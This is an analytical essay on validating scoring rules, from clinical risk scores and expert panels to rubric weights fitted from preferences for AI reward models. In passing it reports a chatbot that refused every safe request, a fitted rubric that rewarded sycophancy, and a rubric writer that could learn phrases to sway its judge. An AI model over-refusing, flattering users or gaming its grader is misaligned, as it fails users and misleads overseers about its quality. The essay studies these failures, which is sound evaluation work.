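If missing an event is 99 times as bad as admitting a patient unnecessarily, doctors should admit patients whose risk is above 1 per cent. A patient with a HEART score of 3 or less falls just under that level by the published rates and can go home, but by the Chinese rates the same patient has a 3 per cent risk and should stay. Lowering the HEART cut-off to 2 would not be enough, because patients at or below 2 still had a risk of about 2 per cent.

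Hospitals rarely agree on a value for M, so researchers often set a target sensitivity instead. Zheng and colleagues cite an international survey in which clinicians wanted rules to catch at least 99 per cent of events. The table gives the share of patients that each score could classify as low risk at three target sensitivities.

| Minimum sensitivity | Best GRACE formula | HEART |
|---|---|---|
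| 95% | 30% (cut-off 81) | 22% (cut-off 3) |
| 98% | 14% (cut-off 64) | 11% (cut-off 2) |
| 99% | Under 10% | 3% (cut-off 1) |

Going from 95 to 99 per cent removes most of the benefit of using a rule to send patients home. The comparison also slightly favours GRACE, because Zheng and colleagues chose its cut-offs on the same patients they used to test them, while HEART's cut-off of 3 was already in use.

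A cut-off that reaches a target in one hospital may miss it in another. The cut-off at which the GRACE formula for death in hospital caught about 95 per cent of events was 55 in one study, 72 in another and 79 in a third. Even rules that rank patients almost identically can need different cut-offs. To catch about 83 per cent of deaths by responding to a quarter of readings, staff would need a cut-off of 4 or more on NEWS but 5 or more on Badriyah and colleagues' score. The cut-offs differ because NEWS gives 2 points for needing extra oxygen and the other score gives 3.

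A consensus cut-off rests on the panel's sense of how many alarms staff can handle and how many missed cases are acceptable. On NEWS, a score of 5 means moderate risk and 7 means high risk. In Edelson and colleagues' data, 51.5 per cent of the readings before a deterioration scored at least 5, and 31.5 per cent scored at least 7. Judging from these figures whether the thresholds are right requires deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one late transfer. Edelson and colleagues note that early warning scores have no defined performance targets.

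### Where fitted rules fail

Fitted rules are prone to shrinkage, and early warning scores illustrate the risks. Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested such scores and judged all of them to be at high risk of bias. A quarter of the development studies had fewer than six patients with the outcome for each candidate item, while Dawes recommends 15 or 20 cases per item. A quarter of the tests on new patients included fewer than 35 people with the outcome, while guidelines call for at least 100. Nobody had tested eight of the scores on new patients, and fewer than one in five of the tests checked calibration. These criticisms also apply to NEWS, because it was among the most frequently tested scores.

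Rules fitted to larger samples lose less accuracy when applied to new patients. TIMI's AUC was 0.65 in the patients used to build it and averaged 0.63 in later tests. GRACE's AUC was 0.83 in the patients used to build it, 0.84 in one new group and 0.79 in another.

A rule fitted to a large sample can still become outdated as medicine changes. The PURSUIT score, fitted to 9,461 heart patients, has no item for troponin because its data predate general use of the test in hospitals. A rule's accuracy can also vary between hospitals, whose patients differ. In Edelson and colleagues' study, the Epic index had an AUC of 0.86 at one site and 0.73 at another, and NEWS ranged from 0.78 to 0.87.

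HEART has no fitted weights and so avoids shrinkage, but its performance still varies from place to place. Zheng and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a HEART cut-off of 3 had a specificity of 47 per cent, compared with 27 per cent among their own patients. In an earlier study, they found that HEART did not improve on usual care in deciding which low-risk patients to discharge.

### What happened to the experts' items

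SOFA stayed the same from 1996 until Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published a revision in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025). A panel of 60 intensive care specialists first proposed a score with eight organ systems, adding the gut and the immune system to the original six. The researchers then checked the proposals against data from 3.34 million intensive care patients in nine countries, 270,108 of whom died there.

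The proposed gut item for SOFA-2 had no association with death in a test on 406,469 patients, and the panel left it out. The panel also left out the immune item because data were lacking and the item did not capture immune failure well enough. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* later tested the immune item on patients from a clinical trial and found that it did not improve predictions of death.

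The data also helped set thresholds for the six remaining systems. For the liver, a patient now gets points as bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears, reaches 1.2, 3, 6 and 12 milligrams per decilitre. The revision raised the AUC only from 0.77 to 0.79, and the intervals overlap. According to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, later studies on other patients have found similar results. The small gain suggests that the original panel did well, even without fitting the score to deaths.

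Death is an imperfect test of a score meant to describe illness. A failing gut, for example, may be a serious problem that doctors treat successfully, so it would not predict death. The revision therefore had a rule that an item's clinical meaning took precedence over its ability to predict death when the experts and the data conflicted.

Fitted scores also change. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, GRACE has reached version 3.0 and is one of the few risk scores tested in randomized trials of whether using the score to guide treatment helps patients.

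The experienced specialists who proposed the gut item reviewed the evidence and discussed the item before including it. Only data on recorded deaths showed that it did not predict death, and HealthBench rubric writers have no comparable outcome data.

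## Checking a rubric when no outcome is recorded

Dawes explains that nobody can fit weights to outcomes when there are too few cases or no measurable outcome. His example of the second situation is graduate admissions. A psychology department would like to admit students who will have fulfilling careers, which he calls "professional self-actualization," but nobody has defined this precisely. Even with a definition, the department could not assess it until at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates.

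The department still has some idea of what such a career depends on. Dawes suggests intelligence, past accomplishments and the ability to "snow" one's colleagues. Test scores, grades and letters of recommendation are rough measures of these, so he proposes adding them up instead of relying on an overall impression of the file.

Dawes's evidence for simple sums comes from short-term outcomes such as first-year grades. Critics doubted that the sums would do as well on long-term outcomes. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so judges would catch up only if formulas lost accuracy much faster than judges did, and that the critics had produced no example of this in 25 years. This is a fair defence of how the items are combined but a weaker defence of the items themselves, because without a recorded outcome nobody can tell whether good letters of recommendation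 lead to a fulfilling career.

A rule can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. In 1970, Dawes suggested that a fellowship committee at the University of Oregon use a point system, based on merit and need, to divide cuts in federal fellowships among departments. He was told that human judgment could not be systematised. Six months later the committee realised that it could not defend cuts made by intuition, and it adopted such a system. The system let the committee explain how it had divided the cuts, even though nobody could have shown which division was correct.

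### What supported the choice of bullet

Dawes's main practical example is the Denver police's use of equally weighted expert ratings to choose a bullet. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) retell it in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Before Hammond and Adelman got involved, the police and their critics had argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed up the question of what a police bullet should accomplish, a matter of value, with factual questions about how each bullet behaves. Adelman later concluded that policymakers should be responsible for the values and technical experts for the facts, and that a formula should combine the two.

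The experts' own ratings supported the final choice, as did the acceptance of the bullet by the city council and the other parties. Dawes does not report any later comparison of shootings with the old and new bullets.

Dawes notes in a footnote that any weighting would have chosen one of the same eight bullets, so a poor set of weights could not have led the city to a bullet that was worse than another on both stopping power and harm. But the experts' ratings determined which bullets were among the eight. If the experts had misjudged how far one bullet penetrates, the best bullet might have been left out, and the footnote would still have been true of their ratings.

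Laboratory tests could have checked the ratings. *Federal Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition Results, Part 2* (Applegate, 1975) outlines a year-long federal programme at an army ballistics laboratory. The programme's conclusions covered stopping power and the hazard to bystanders. But no test could have settled whether stopping an attacker should count as much as sparing a bystander, because the weights expressed what the city wanted and there was no outcome to fit them to.

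Most rubric weights depend on both facts and values. The 10 points for telling the haemophilia patient's carer to call for help reflect a belief that calling early saves lives, which hospital records could test. They also reflect a view of how much worse a delayed call is than a missing detail about clotting factor, which has to be justified by argument rather than data.

Dhami and Mumpower describe two 1954 studies by Hammond's students that show what researchers lose without an outcome. Todd asked ten clinicians to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from an inkblot test. He had the patients' IQ scores, so he could show that some clinicians relied on signs unrelated to IQ and others ignored useful ones. Herring asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. She had no objective outcome, so she could only compare the judgments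 of a medic and a psychologist with each other. Hammond later distinguished coherence, which is internal consistency, from correspondence, which is agreement with the facts.

### Asking experts whether each item belongs

The best-known check on a list of items comes from the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe, who published it in 1975. He was concerned with employment tests, and Genareo (2023) quotes his definition in *Calculating CVR*: a test has content validity to the extent that it overlaps with the ability to do the job. A panel of experts votes on whether each item is essential, and the votes give a content validity ratio:

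ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If 8 of 10 experts call an item essential, its content validity ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ 5, or 0.6. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do.

Lawshe's article includes a table of minimum ratios, meant to rule out agreement by chance. The last column below gives the probability of getting at least that many votes if every expert voted by coin toss.

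| Panel | Votes for "essential" | Ratio | Lawshe's minimum | Chance with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1% |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |

Under Lawshe's original minimums, eight votes out of ten are just too few, and a panel of five has to be unanimous. In *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, Ayre and Scally (2014) point out that researchers used these minimums widely although nobody had reported how they were calculated.

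Summaries of a whole rubric need care too. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers were calculating the index in two ways under the same name. Suppose five experts review ten items, all five approve half of the items, and four of the five approve the rest. The average approval is 90 per cent, but only 50 per cent of the items have unanimous approval. A developer who reports only "a content validity index of 0.9" has used the more flattering method without naming it.

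The ratio can identify items that the experts think don't belong, but not items that are missing, as the teaching site Statistics By Jim notes, because the panel votes only on the items it is given. It also measures how many experts consider an item essential, not how much the item matters. An item that all ten experts consider barely essential gets a ratio of 1, while one that only six consider vital gets 0.2.

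The Delphi method, in which experts revise their ratings after seeing one another's, lets panel members propose new items, so it has some chance of finding a missing one. It also lets a dissenter explain an objection before the others revise their ratings. If nine physicians want to reward a piece of advice and the tenth knows of a trial in which it did harm, a single round of voting would give a ratio of 0.8 and the item would pass.

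In a Delphi panel, the tenth physician can describe the trial and change the others' minds. But she may give way to the majority, and then the final round will show unanimous support for the harmful item. The method is designed to bring opinions closer together, so convergence is poor evidence that the panel was right.

### Comparing the scores with something else

Experts' opinions of the items are not the only evidence available. Researchers can also look at how the finished scores behave, for example by comparing them with another measure of the same thing, such as physicians' overall ratings of the same answers. If the two disagree badly, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose that rubric scores correlate 0.8 with physicians' ratings, and that the ratings correlate 0.5 with how patients fare. The rubric's own correlation with how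 patients fare must then lie between

0.8 × 0.5 − √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.5²) = −0.12

and

0.8 × 0.5 + √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.92

A rubric could therefore match the physicians' ratings closely and still be useless for predicting what happens to patients. The match could come entirely from something unrelated to patients' outcomes, such as a polished style. This is why psychologists also check that scores do not follow things they are not meant to measure, which for a chatbot rubric would include the length of the answer. Developers often compare rubrics with preference labels instead of physicians' ratings, and the same limits apply.

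A known-groups test compares a rubric's scores for people or answers that ought to differ. Specialists should score higher than students, and an answer with the correct dose should score higher than a copy with the dose changed. Comparing the two versions of an answer is the better test because they differ only in the dose. Specialists may also write longer and more fluent answers than students, so an item that merely rewards length would pass the comparison of specialists with students.

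This kind of test can expose a reversed item, which a vote is unlikely to do. It exposed two in the TRAP-18, but the groups compared there, attackers and non-attackers, differed in what they had done. When groups differ only in reputation or training, the test can show only that an item favours the people already thought to be better.

Meehl and Lee Cronbach proposed a broader approach in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for qualities such as anxiety, for which no single outcome is the right answer. Researchers would state how the quality should relate to other things, check those predictions, and revise the test or the theory when the predictions fail. A developer could do this for a rubric that scores "quality of health advice." Scores should rise when a model can consult clinical guidelines, stay the same when someone rewords an answer without changing its content, and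 fall when someone removes an important warning.

Each prediction that comes true makes it more likely that the rubric measures something like good advice. But some of the predictions must be about things people can observe outside the theory. If the network compares the rubric only with other experts' opinions and other rubrics, they can all agree and still share the same fault.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, treats validation as an argument. The developer writes down every step from the marks to the decision based on them and looks for evidence for each step. The table applies Kane's usual steps to a benchmark of health advice.

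| Step | Claim | Evidence that developers can collect without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge model marks the items correctly | Agreement with physicians |
| Generalization | The score would be similar with other questions and other graders | Repeating the test with new questions and judge models |
| Extrapolation | Higher-scoring answers help real patients more | Indirect only, such as the reasons physicians give for each item |
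| Decision | Choosing the higher-scoring model is better for patients | Indirect only, because it depends on extrapolation |

Most published checks on AI rubrics concern scoring, such as whether a judge model agrees with physicians. Kane's method shows that good agreement does not support the last two steps, but using the method does not produce the missing evidence.

### Estimating accuracy from the graders' disagreements

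Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a test for a disease that no existing test identifies with certainty. Statisticians handle it with latent class models, which treat each patient's true state as unknown and estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often they agree. The same method could estimate how accurately several graders mark a rubric item when the correct marks are unknown.

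Two graders are not enough to work out how accurate each one is. Their marks can combine in four ways (both yes, both no, and two kinds of disagreement), and because the four shares add up to 1, the data supply only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of answers that truly meet the item, and each grader's accuracy on answers that meet it and on answers that do not. With a third grader, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, so the unknowns can be calculated.

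The calculation is short if each grader is right equally often on both kinds of answer. Let AB be twice the rate at which graders A and B agree, minus 1, and define AC and BC in the same way. If the graders make their errors independently,

(2 × accuracy of A − 1)² = AB × AC ÷ BC

Suppose A is a physician and B and C are judge models. The table gives two cases, one with independent errors and one in which the judge models make mostly the same errors.

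| | Independent errors | Judge models share errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of A, B and C | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 70%, 70% |
| Agreement of A with B | 74% | 66% |
| Agreement of A with C | 66% | 66% |
| Agreement of B with C | 62% | 96% |
| Estimated accuracy of A, B and C | 90%, 80%, 70% | 67%, 98%, 98% |

With independent errors, the method recovers all three accuracies exactly. With shared errors, it estimates that the physician is far less accurate than the judge models, when the physician is actually much more accurate. The formula cannot separate agreement caused by shared mistakes from agreement on correct answers, so both raise the models' estimated accuracy.

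Shared errors are a realistic worry for rubrics, since the language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested agreed more with one another than with human marks. Given such data, a latent class model that assumes graders err independently would tend to estimate that the humans were the less accurate graders. That estimate might be correct, but there is no way to tell from the marks alone. With four or more graders, statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but different assumptions about which graders share them can fit the data about equally well and give different accuracies.

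Even a perfect estimate would measure only how accurately the grader marks answers. It would show how often the grader correctly decides whether an answer mentions fluids, but not whether mentioning fluids deserves 7 points.

### Do the weights follow a panel's order?

Lawshe's vote can also be used to check weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), of the data company Snorkel AI, do this in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* for 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half come from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

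OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played every member of the paper's expert panel. For each task, it wrote five one-line profiles of suitable experts and then voted in the role of each. For a review of ambulance crews' handling of heart attacks, the five were a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

The first test asks whether items with more points also have higher ratios. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The second test asks how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one essential item and meets everything else. Aich and colleagues count an item as essential if its ratio is above zero, which takes three votes out of five, and they report the worst case:

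score kept = 1 − (smallest weight of any essential item ÷ total of all weights, ignoring signs)

If three essential items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that fails only the 2-point item still scores 0.8. In one of the paper's examples of bad weighting, a rubric for a decision memo gives 5 points each for the right filename, an error figure and clear headings, but 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 of 16 points, or 0.94.

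To see how the measures respond to bad weights, the researchers also moved points from essential items to the others in 35 of the rubrics. The amounts in the column headings are calculated from the drop in the essential items' share.

| Measure | All 60 rubrics | The 35, unchanged | A quarter of points moved | Almost half moved | Almost two-thirds moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of weights and votes | 0.195 | 0.189 | −0.522 | −0.562 | −0.562 |
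| Share of points on essential items | 0.835 | 0.717 | 0.471 | 0.246 | 0.083 |
| Score kept after failing one essential item | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

The rank correlation for the original rubrics is based on only 48 of them, because in the other 12 the panel gave every item the same ratio. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48, and Aich and colleagues say these rubrics weight their items "backwards."

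That seems too strong. Lawshe's ratio counts votes, so the test compares how important the writer thought an item was with how many of five versions of one model called it essential. The correlations are also noisy. The rubrics averaged about 15 items, judging by how many the researchers added when they duplicated half of them, and the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of 15 items has a standard deviation of about 0.27. If every rubric had a true correlation of about 0.2, chance alone would make roughly 11 of the 48 measured correlations negative.

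The more solid result is that, on average, the experts' weights were only weakly related to GPT-5.5's votes, although 83.5 per cent of the points were on items that the model rated essential. Without outcomes, the study cannot show whether the weights or the votes better reflected what mattered.

The figure of 0.95 for the score kept also depends heavily on the rubric's length. In a rubric of 15 equally weighted essential items, an answer that fails one of them keeps 14/15, or 0.93. Under any other weighting, an answer that fails only the lightest item would keep more. The average rubric is therefore close to the best that a plain sum of that length can do. Long rubrics do have this weakness, but the remedy is a veto or fewer items rather than better-calibrated points. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover penalties and vetoes.

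The researchers also damaged the wording or the list of items in 720 copies of the rubrics. Replacing items with superficial stand-ins, such as the presence of a keyword, lowered the average ratio by 2.8 standard deviations, the largest effect in the study. A panel of three models from Anthropic and Google gave a similar result. Vague wording was harder to detect. Deleting half of the items had no significant effect on the average ratio, and the panel found no fault with the items that remained. Apart from the number of items, the only measure that changed was one that compares the rubric with a list of objectives written by the model, and it fell by only 0.4 standard deviations.

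Merging two items into one improved the rubric's score on one measure of relevance, because a merged item addresses more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics by that measure would get items that are hard to mark.

A simple statistical classifier used the pattern of changes to identify the type of damage correctly in 75.0 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault, was correct in 56.7 per cent. But the classifier had the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version, as would someone checking a new rubric. The test also assumes that the experts' rubrics are sound, and it covers only faults that the researchers knew how to insert.

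### Why agreement is not accuracy

Experts' votes on whether an item belongs in a rubric are strong evidence only if the experts' errors are independent. Suppose that each expert has a 70 per cent chance of judging an item correctly, and that before the vote the item is as likely to belong as not. If ten experts judge independently and eight vote for the item, the odds that it belongs are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. If all ten are repeating what one textbook taught them, their votes count as one, and the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Real panels fall somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from the vote count alone.

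Five profiles played by GPT-5.5 probably amount to little more than one independent voter. They may approach a task differently, but all five draw on what one model learned in training. Using models from several companies helps less than it seems to, because the companies train on much of the same text. Human specialists read the same guidelines and train in the same hospitals, so they have the same problem to a lesser degree.

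A rubric item might reward reassuring the user that a symptom is usually harmless. Physicians might rate the item as essential because they value a calm manner, and judge models could mark it consistently. Specialists' answers might contain such reassurance more often than students' answers, and the scores might track physicians' overall ratings. The item would then pass every check described here, even if users who read the reassurance went to hospital too late.

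None of the checks can link a score to a level of risk, either. Without event rates like those behind the HEART score, the developer of a health rubric cannot say how often an answer that scores 0.6 leads to harm, or whether 0.7 would be safe enough. The physicians whose ratings helped set the ClinConsensus cut-off judged which answers were acceptable, but they did not know what had happened to anyone who followed the advice.

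## Learning the weights from preferences and later outcomes

The developer of a health rubric may never learn what happened to the people who followed the advice, but can easily ask readers which of two answers they prefer. AI companies collect these preferences in large numbers, and a standard statistical method can turn them into weights. The rubric then becomes a partly fitted rule, with weights learned from preferences and items still written by experts or a language model.

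### From preferences to weights

The method, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each answer a score. For a rubric, the score is the weighted sum of the item marks. The model assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = e^(A's score) ÷ [ e^(A's score) + e^(B's score) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(A's score) gives

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ [ 1 + e^−(A's score − B's score) ]

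This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and the chance approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. Items that both answers meet, or both fail, cancel out.

Suppose three items have weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. Answer A meets the first and third, so it scores 0.9. Answer B meets only the second and scores 0.4. The difference is 0.5, so the chance that a reader prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or 62 per cent.

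Fitting starts from the readers' choices and looks for the weights that make those choices most probable. A program can do this in small steps. If a reader chose A, the program changes each weight by

step size × (1 − predicted chance of A) × (A's mark − B's mark)

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.24, 0.36 and −0.26, and the predicted chance of A rises to 65 per cent. If the prediction had already been 99 per cent, the weights would hardly have changed. The program goes through all the pairs repeatedly until the increases and decreases balance.

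*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) applies the same model without rubric items, estimating a separate strength for each research proposal from its wins and losses against other proposals. This method can't score a new proposal until it has been compared with others, whereas item weights can be used to score any new answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's four strict assumptions: preferences are consistent across chains of answers, a single score for each answer determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the rest. If readers then prefer A to B 62 per cent of the time and B to C equally often, they should prefer A to C 73 per cent of the time. Real readers often break these assumptions, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns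 that the assumed structure may not hold.

### Weights fitted to a written policy

An influential early version, from OpenAI, set the weights without human preference labels. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely while still answering safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. They wrote short true-or-false statements about an answer, for example that it contains a brief apology or criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities and a few summary features gave 18 to 23 numbers per answer, depending on the type of request.

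A model then wrote four answers of specified kinds to each of about 6,700 prompts. When the chatbot should refuse, the four were an ideal refusal, two deliberately flawed refusals, and an answer containing the forbidden material. The policy determined their ranking, so nobody had to compare them.

The fitted rule corrected an existing reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a single score, which had been trained only on helpfulness labels. A program adjusted the rule's weights so that, as far as possible, the reward model's score plus the weighted sum was at least 1 point higher for the better answer. If the reward model gave the better answer 1.5 and the worse one 2.0, the rule had to favour the better answer by at least 1.5 to reach that margin.

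Mu and colleagues trained three chatbots, and researchers on the team judged their answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The figures are percentages.

| Reward used in training | Answers free of forbidden material | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and the fitted rule | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

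The fitted rule has the best combined score, which counts both kinds of mistake about equally. Someone who cared much more about avoiding forbidden material would choose the chatbot trained on human labels. The first version of that chatbot had to be corrected because it refused every safe request in the test. This happened because the annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals.

Mu and colleagues found that they needed only about 300 prompts per category to learn the weights. That is roughly 60 answers per weight, well above Dawes's 15 or 20 cases per item. But a model had planted the flaws in those answers, so they were easier to learn from than ordinary conversations. The researchers also judged the chatbots against the policy that had supplied the rankings, so the test measured how well the chatbots followed that policy.

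Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted weights to a much longer list. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, covering behaviour such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. Three smaller models each marked a set of answers on the items and ranked the same answers with the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted the weights so that a weighted sum of the marks would reproduce the ranking. Each model supplied both the marks and the rankings, and the researchers went on to train that same model, so any misreading of the constitution could enter at every stage.

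### Fitting the wording of the items

Other methods use preferences to decide what the items should say, without giving them numerical weights. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a pair of answers and a known preference between them. A language model writes items that could explain the preference, and a judge model uses them to choose between the answers. If the judge picks the wrong one, the language model revises the items, up to ten times. A program then selects about 60 items with different meanings and arranges them under five headings.

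The process stopped after 70 pairs because new items mostly repeated old ones. With the finished list, a small judge model agreed with 80.9 per cent of the preferences in the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 78.2 per cent for a reward model of similar size trained on 26 million pairs.

The comparison overstates how much the 70 labels contribute. The judge model scored 74.4 per cent with no rubric, so most of its accuracy did not come from the labels. An earlier method of extracting principles from preferences did almost as well as the new one, averaging 84.5 per cent over four tests against 84.6. A different reward model averaged 90.9.

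In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a large model examine both answers in a pair, quote the passages that mattered, and turn the differences into a short list of criteria. They kept a list only if a judge model using it chose the preferred answer, and then trained a smaller model to write such lists. Without the detailed comparison of the answers, the average score on three tests fell from 85.8 to 79.0 per cent. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 12,000 raised the average only from 85.6 to 86.0 per cent.

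The smaller model reads both answers before it writes the items. In one case, one of the two summaries broke off mid-sentence, and the model wrote an item saying that a summary must not do that. A physician writing items for HealthBench has to anticipate such faults. Items written after the answers may be justifications for a choice the model has already made, and a different pair of answers to the same question would produce different items.

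Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use one model to write rubric items from the question alone and another to judge answers. They train the two models in turn, rewarding each when the judge's verdict matches the label. For a question about whether a thumb war is violent, the first item required the answer to address thumb wars, so the judge rejected an answer about armed conflict. The items are also marked "hard rule" or "principle," which serve as weights expressed in words.

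This method averaged 74.8 per cent over ten tests, against 70.1 for a rubric model trained only to imitate examples. Its lead was smaller on writing tasks, which were absent from the training data, at 63.2 to 60.3. Because the two models are trained together, the rubric writer is rewarded for influencing one particular judge, and it could learn phrases that sway that judge without describing a better answer.

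In all three methods, the judge reads the items and picks a winner instead of adding up marks. This resembles structured professional judgment, with preferences used to improve the checklist.

### Weights that change during a conversation

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) fit both items and weights for emotional support, where a distressed person may first need comfort and later practical help. At each turn, a model writes new items under three headings (understanding, emotional validation, and helping the person move forward) and divides the weight among them.

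The model first learned from 1,500 example rubrics, then from 2,800 pairs of answers, each compared by three human votes. It earned a reward when its rubric scored the preferred answer higher, and another when the heading with the most weight matched the main kind of support in the preferred answer. Before the preference training, emotional validation never dominated. Afterwards it had the most weight in early turns, until understanding overtook it at around the eighth.

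On 166 new pairs, training on preferences raised the share in which the preferred answer won from 47.6 to 59.4 per cent. But many of the failures before training were ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the share rises from about 60 to 65 per cent, a modest gain for such a small test.

The effect on chatbots trained with these rubrics looks much larger. In conversations with simulated users, the full method scored 91.4, the version with equal weights 64.2, and the version with a fixed set of items 41.6. The items again seem to matter more than the weights, but even the loss from equal weights is surprising. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the three headings vary equally and independently, a total with those weights correlates 0.98 with an equally weighted total.

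Training may magnify small differences, and other turns may have more unequal weights. The choice of judge may be another reason, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro both helped produce the example rubrics and judged this comparison. Yang and colleagues, whose weights come from comparing items rather than answers, also report a larger effect in training than in ranking. Training with their weights raised a small model's win rate on a general chat test by 41 per cent over the untrained model, compared with 14 per cent for equal weights.

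The table shows which part of the rubric each method fits. The last two columns give the percentage agreement with recorded preferences. The tests differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Work | Fitted part | Source of the labels | Baseline | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Weights | A written policy | Other measures | Other measures |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Weights | Rankings by the model to be trained | Other measures | Other measures |
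| Xie and colleagues | Item wording | 70 pairs | 74.4 (no rubric) | 80.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Item wording | 3,000 pairs | 76.4 (no rubric) | 85.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Item wording and the judge | An existing set of preference pairs | 58.9 (untrained) | 74.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Item wording and weights | 2,800 pairs | 49.3 (untrained) | 59.4 |

### Whose judgment the weights copy

Preference labels record judgments rather than outcomes, so weights fitted to them model the people who made those judgments. The weights give the same gain in consistency as Goldberg's formulas, but they repeat any mistake that most of those people share.

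Mu and colleagues found that when annotators ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A rubric fitted to those rankings could give the hotline number a positive weight, and more labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

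Length is a more common example. If two answers differ only in length and readers choose the longer one 62 per cent of the time, the fitted weight on length is about 0.5. If length were deleted from the list, an item that rewards detail would pick up part of the readers' preference for length, because detailed answers are usually longer. It is better to include length while fitting, so that the other weights are estimated separately from it, and then set its weight to zero.

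Gaebler and colleagues corrected a fitted rubric in this way. They found that it rewarded sycophancy, or agreement with whatever opinion the user expressed, and changed the weight to penalise sycophancy. Models trained with the corrected rubric were much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. In another experiment, they fitted ordinary reward models and a rubric to labels with a deliberate gender bias. The ordinary models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric passed on much less of it because it could use only the listed items.

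An item can therefore improve the match with the labels but make the rubric worse. Gaebler and colleagues cite work by Zanger-Tishler showing this for biased records in general. They also cite a health programme that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, which led to a racial disparity in who received care.

The fitted weights also depend on who supplies the judgments. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights on 87 attributes to the choices of several judge models. Following instructions outweighed correctness for one model, and empathy outweighed it for another. Long-windedness counted in favour of an answer in one set of preference data and against it in another. Neither data set shows whether it should count for or against an answer when a patient is reading medical advice.

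### Too few labels, overlapping items and old weights

Most HealthBench items apply to one conversation, so their weights can be learned only from comparisons of answers to that conversation. Suppose an item is the only difference between the answers in each pair. If readers prefer the answer that meets it in 30 of 40 pairs, its estimated weight is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or 1.1, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.4 to 1.8. If they prefer it in 7 of 10 pairs, the estimate is 0.85 and the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so ten comparisons are too few to show even whether the weight is positive.

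Developers can get round this by sharing weights among prompts. Mu and colleagues used one set of weights for each type of request, and Huang and colleagues trained a model to predict suitable weights from the conversation. Sharing works only for items general enough to recur, and even in a general list, some items can be left without weights. Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to only 89 of their 329 items, because many of the others described behaviour that rarely or never appeared in the answers.

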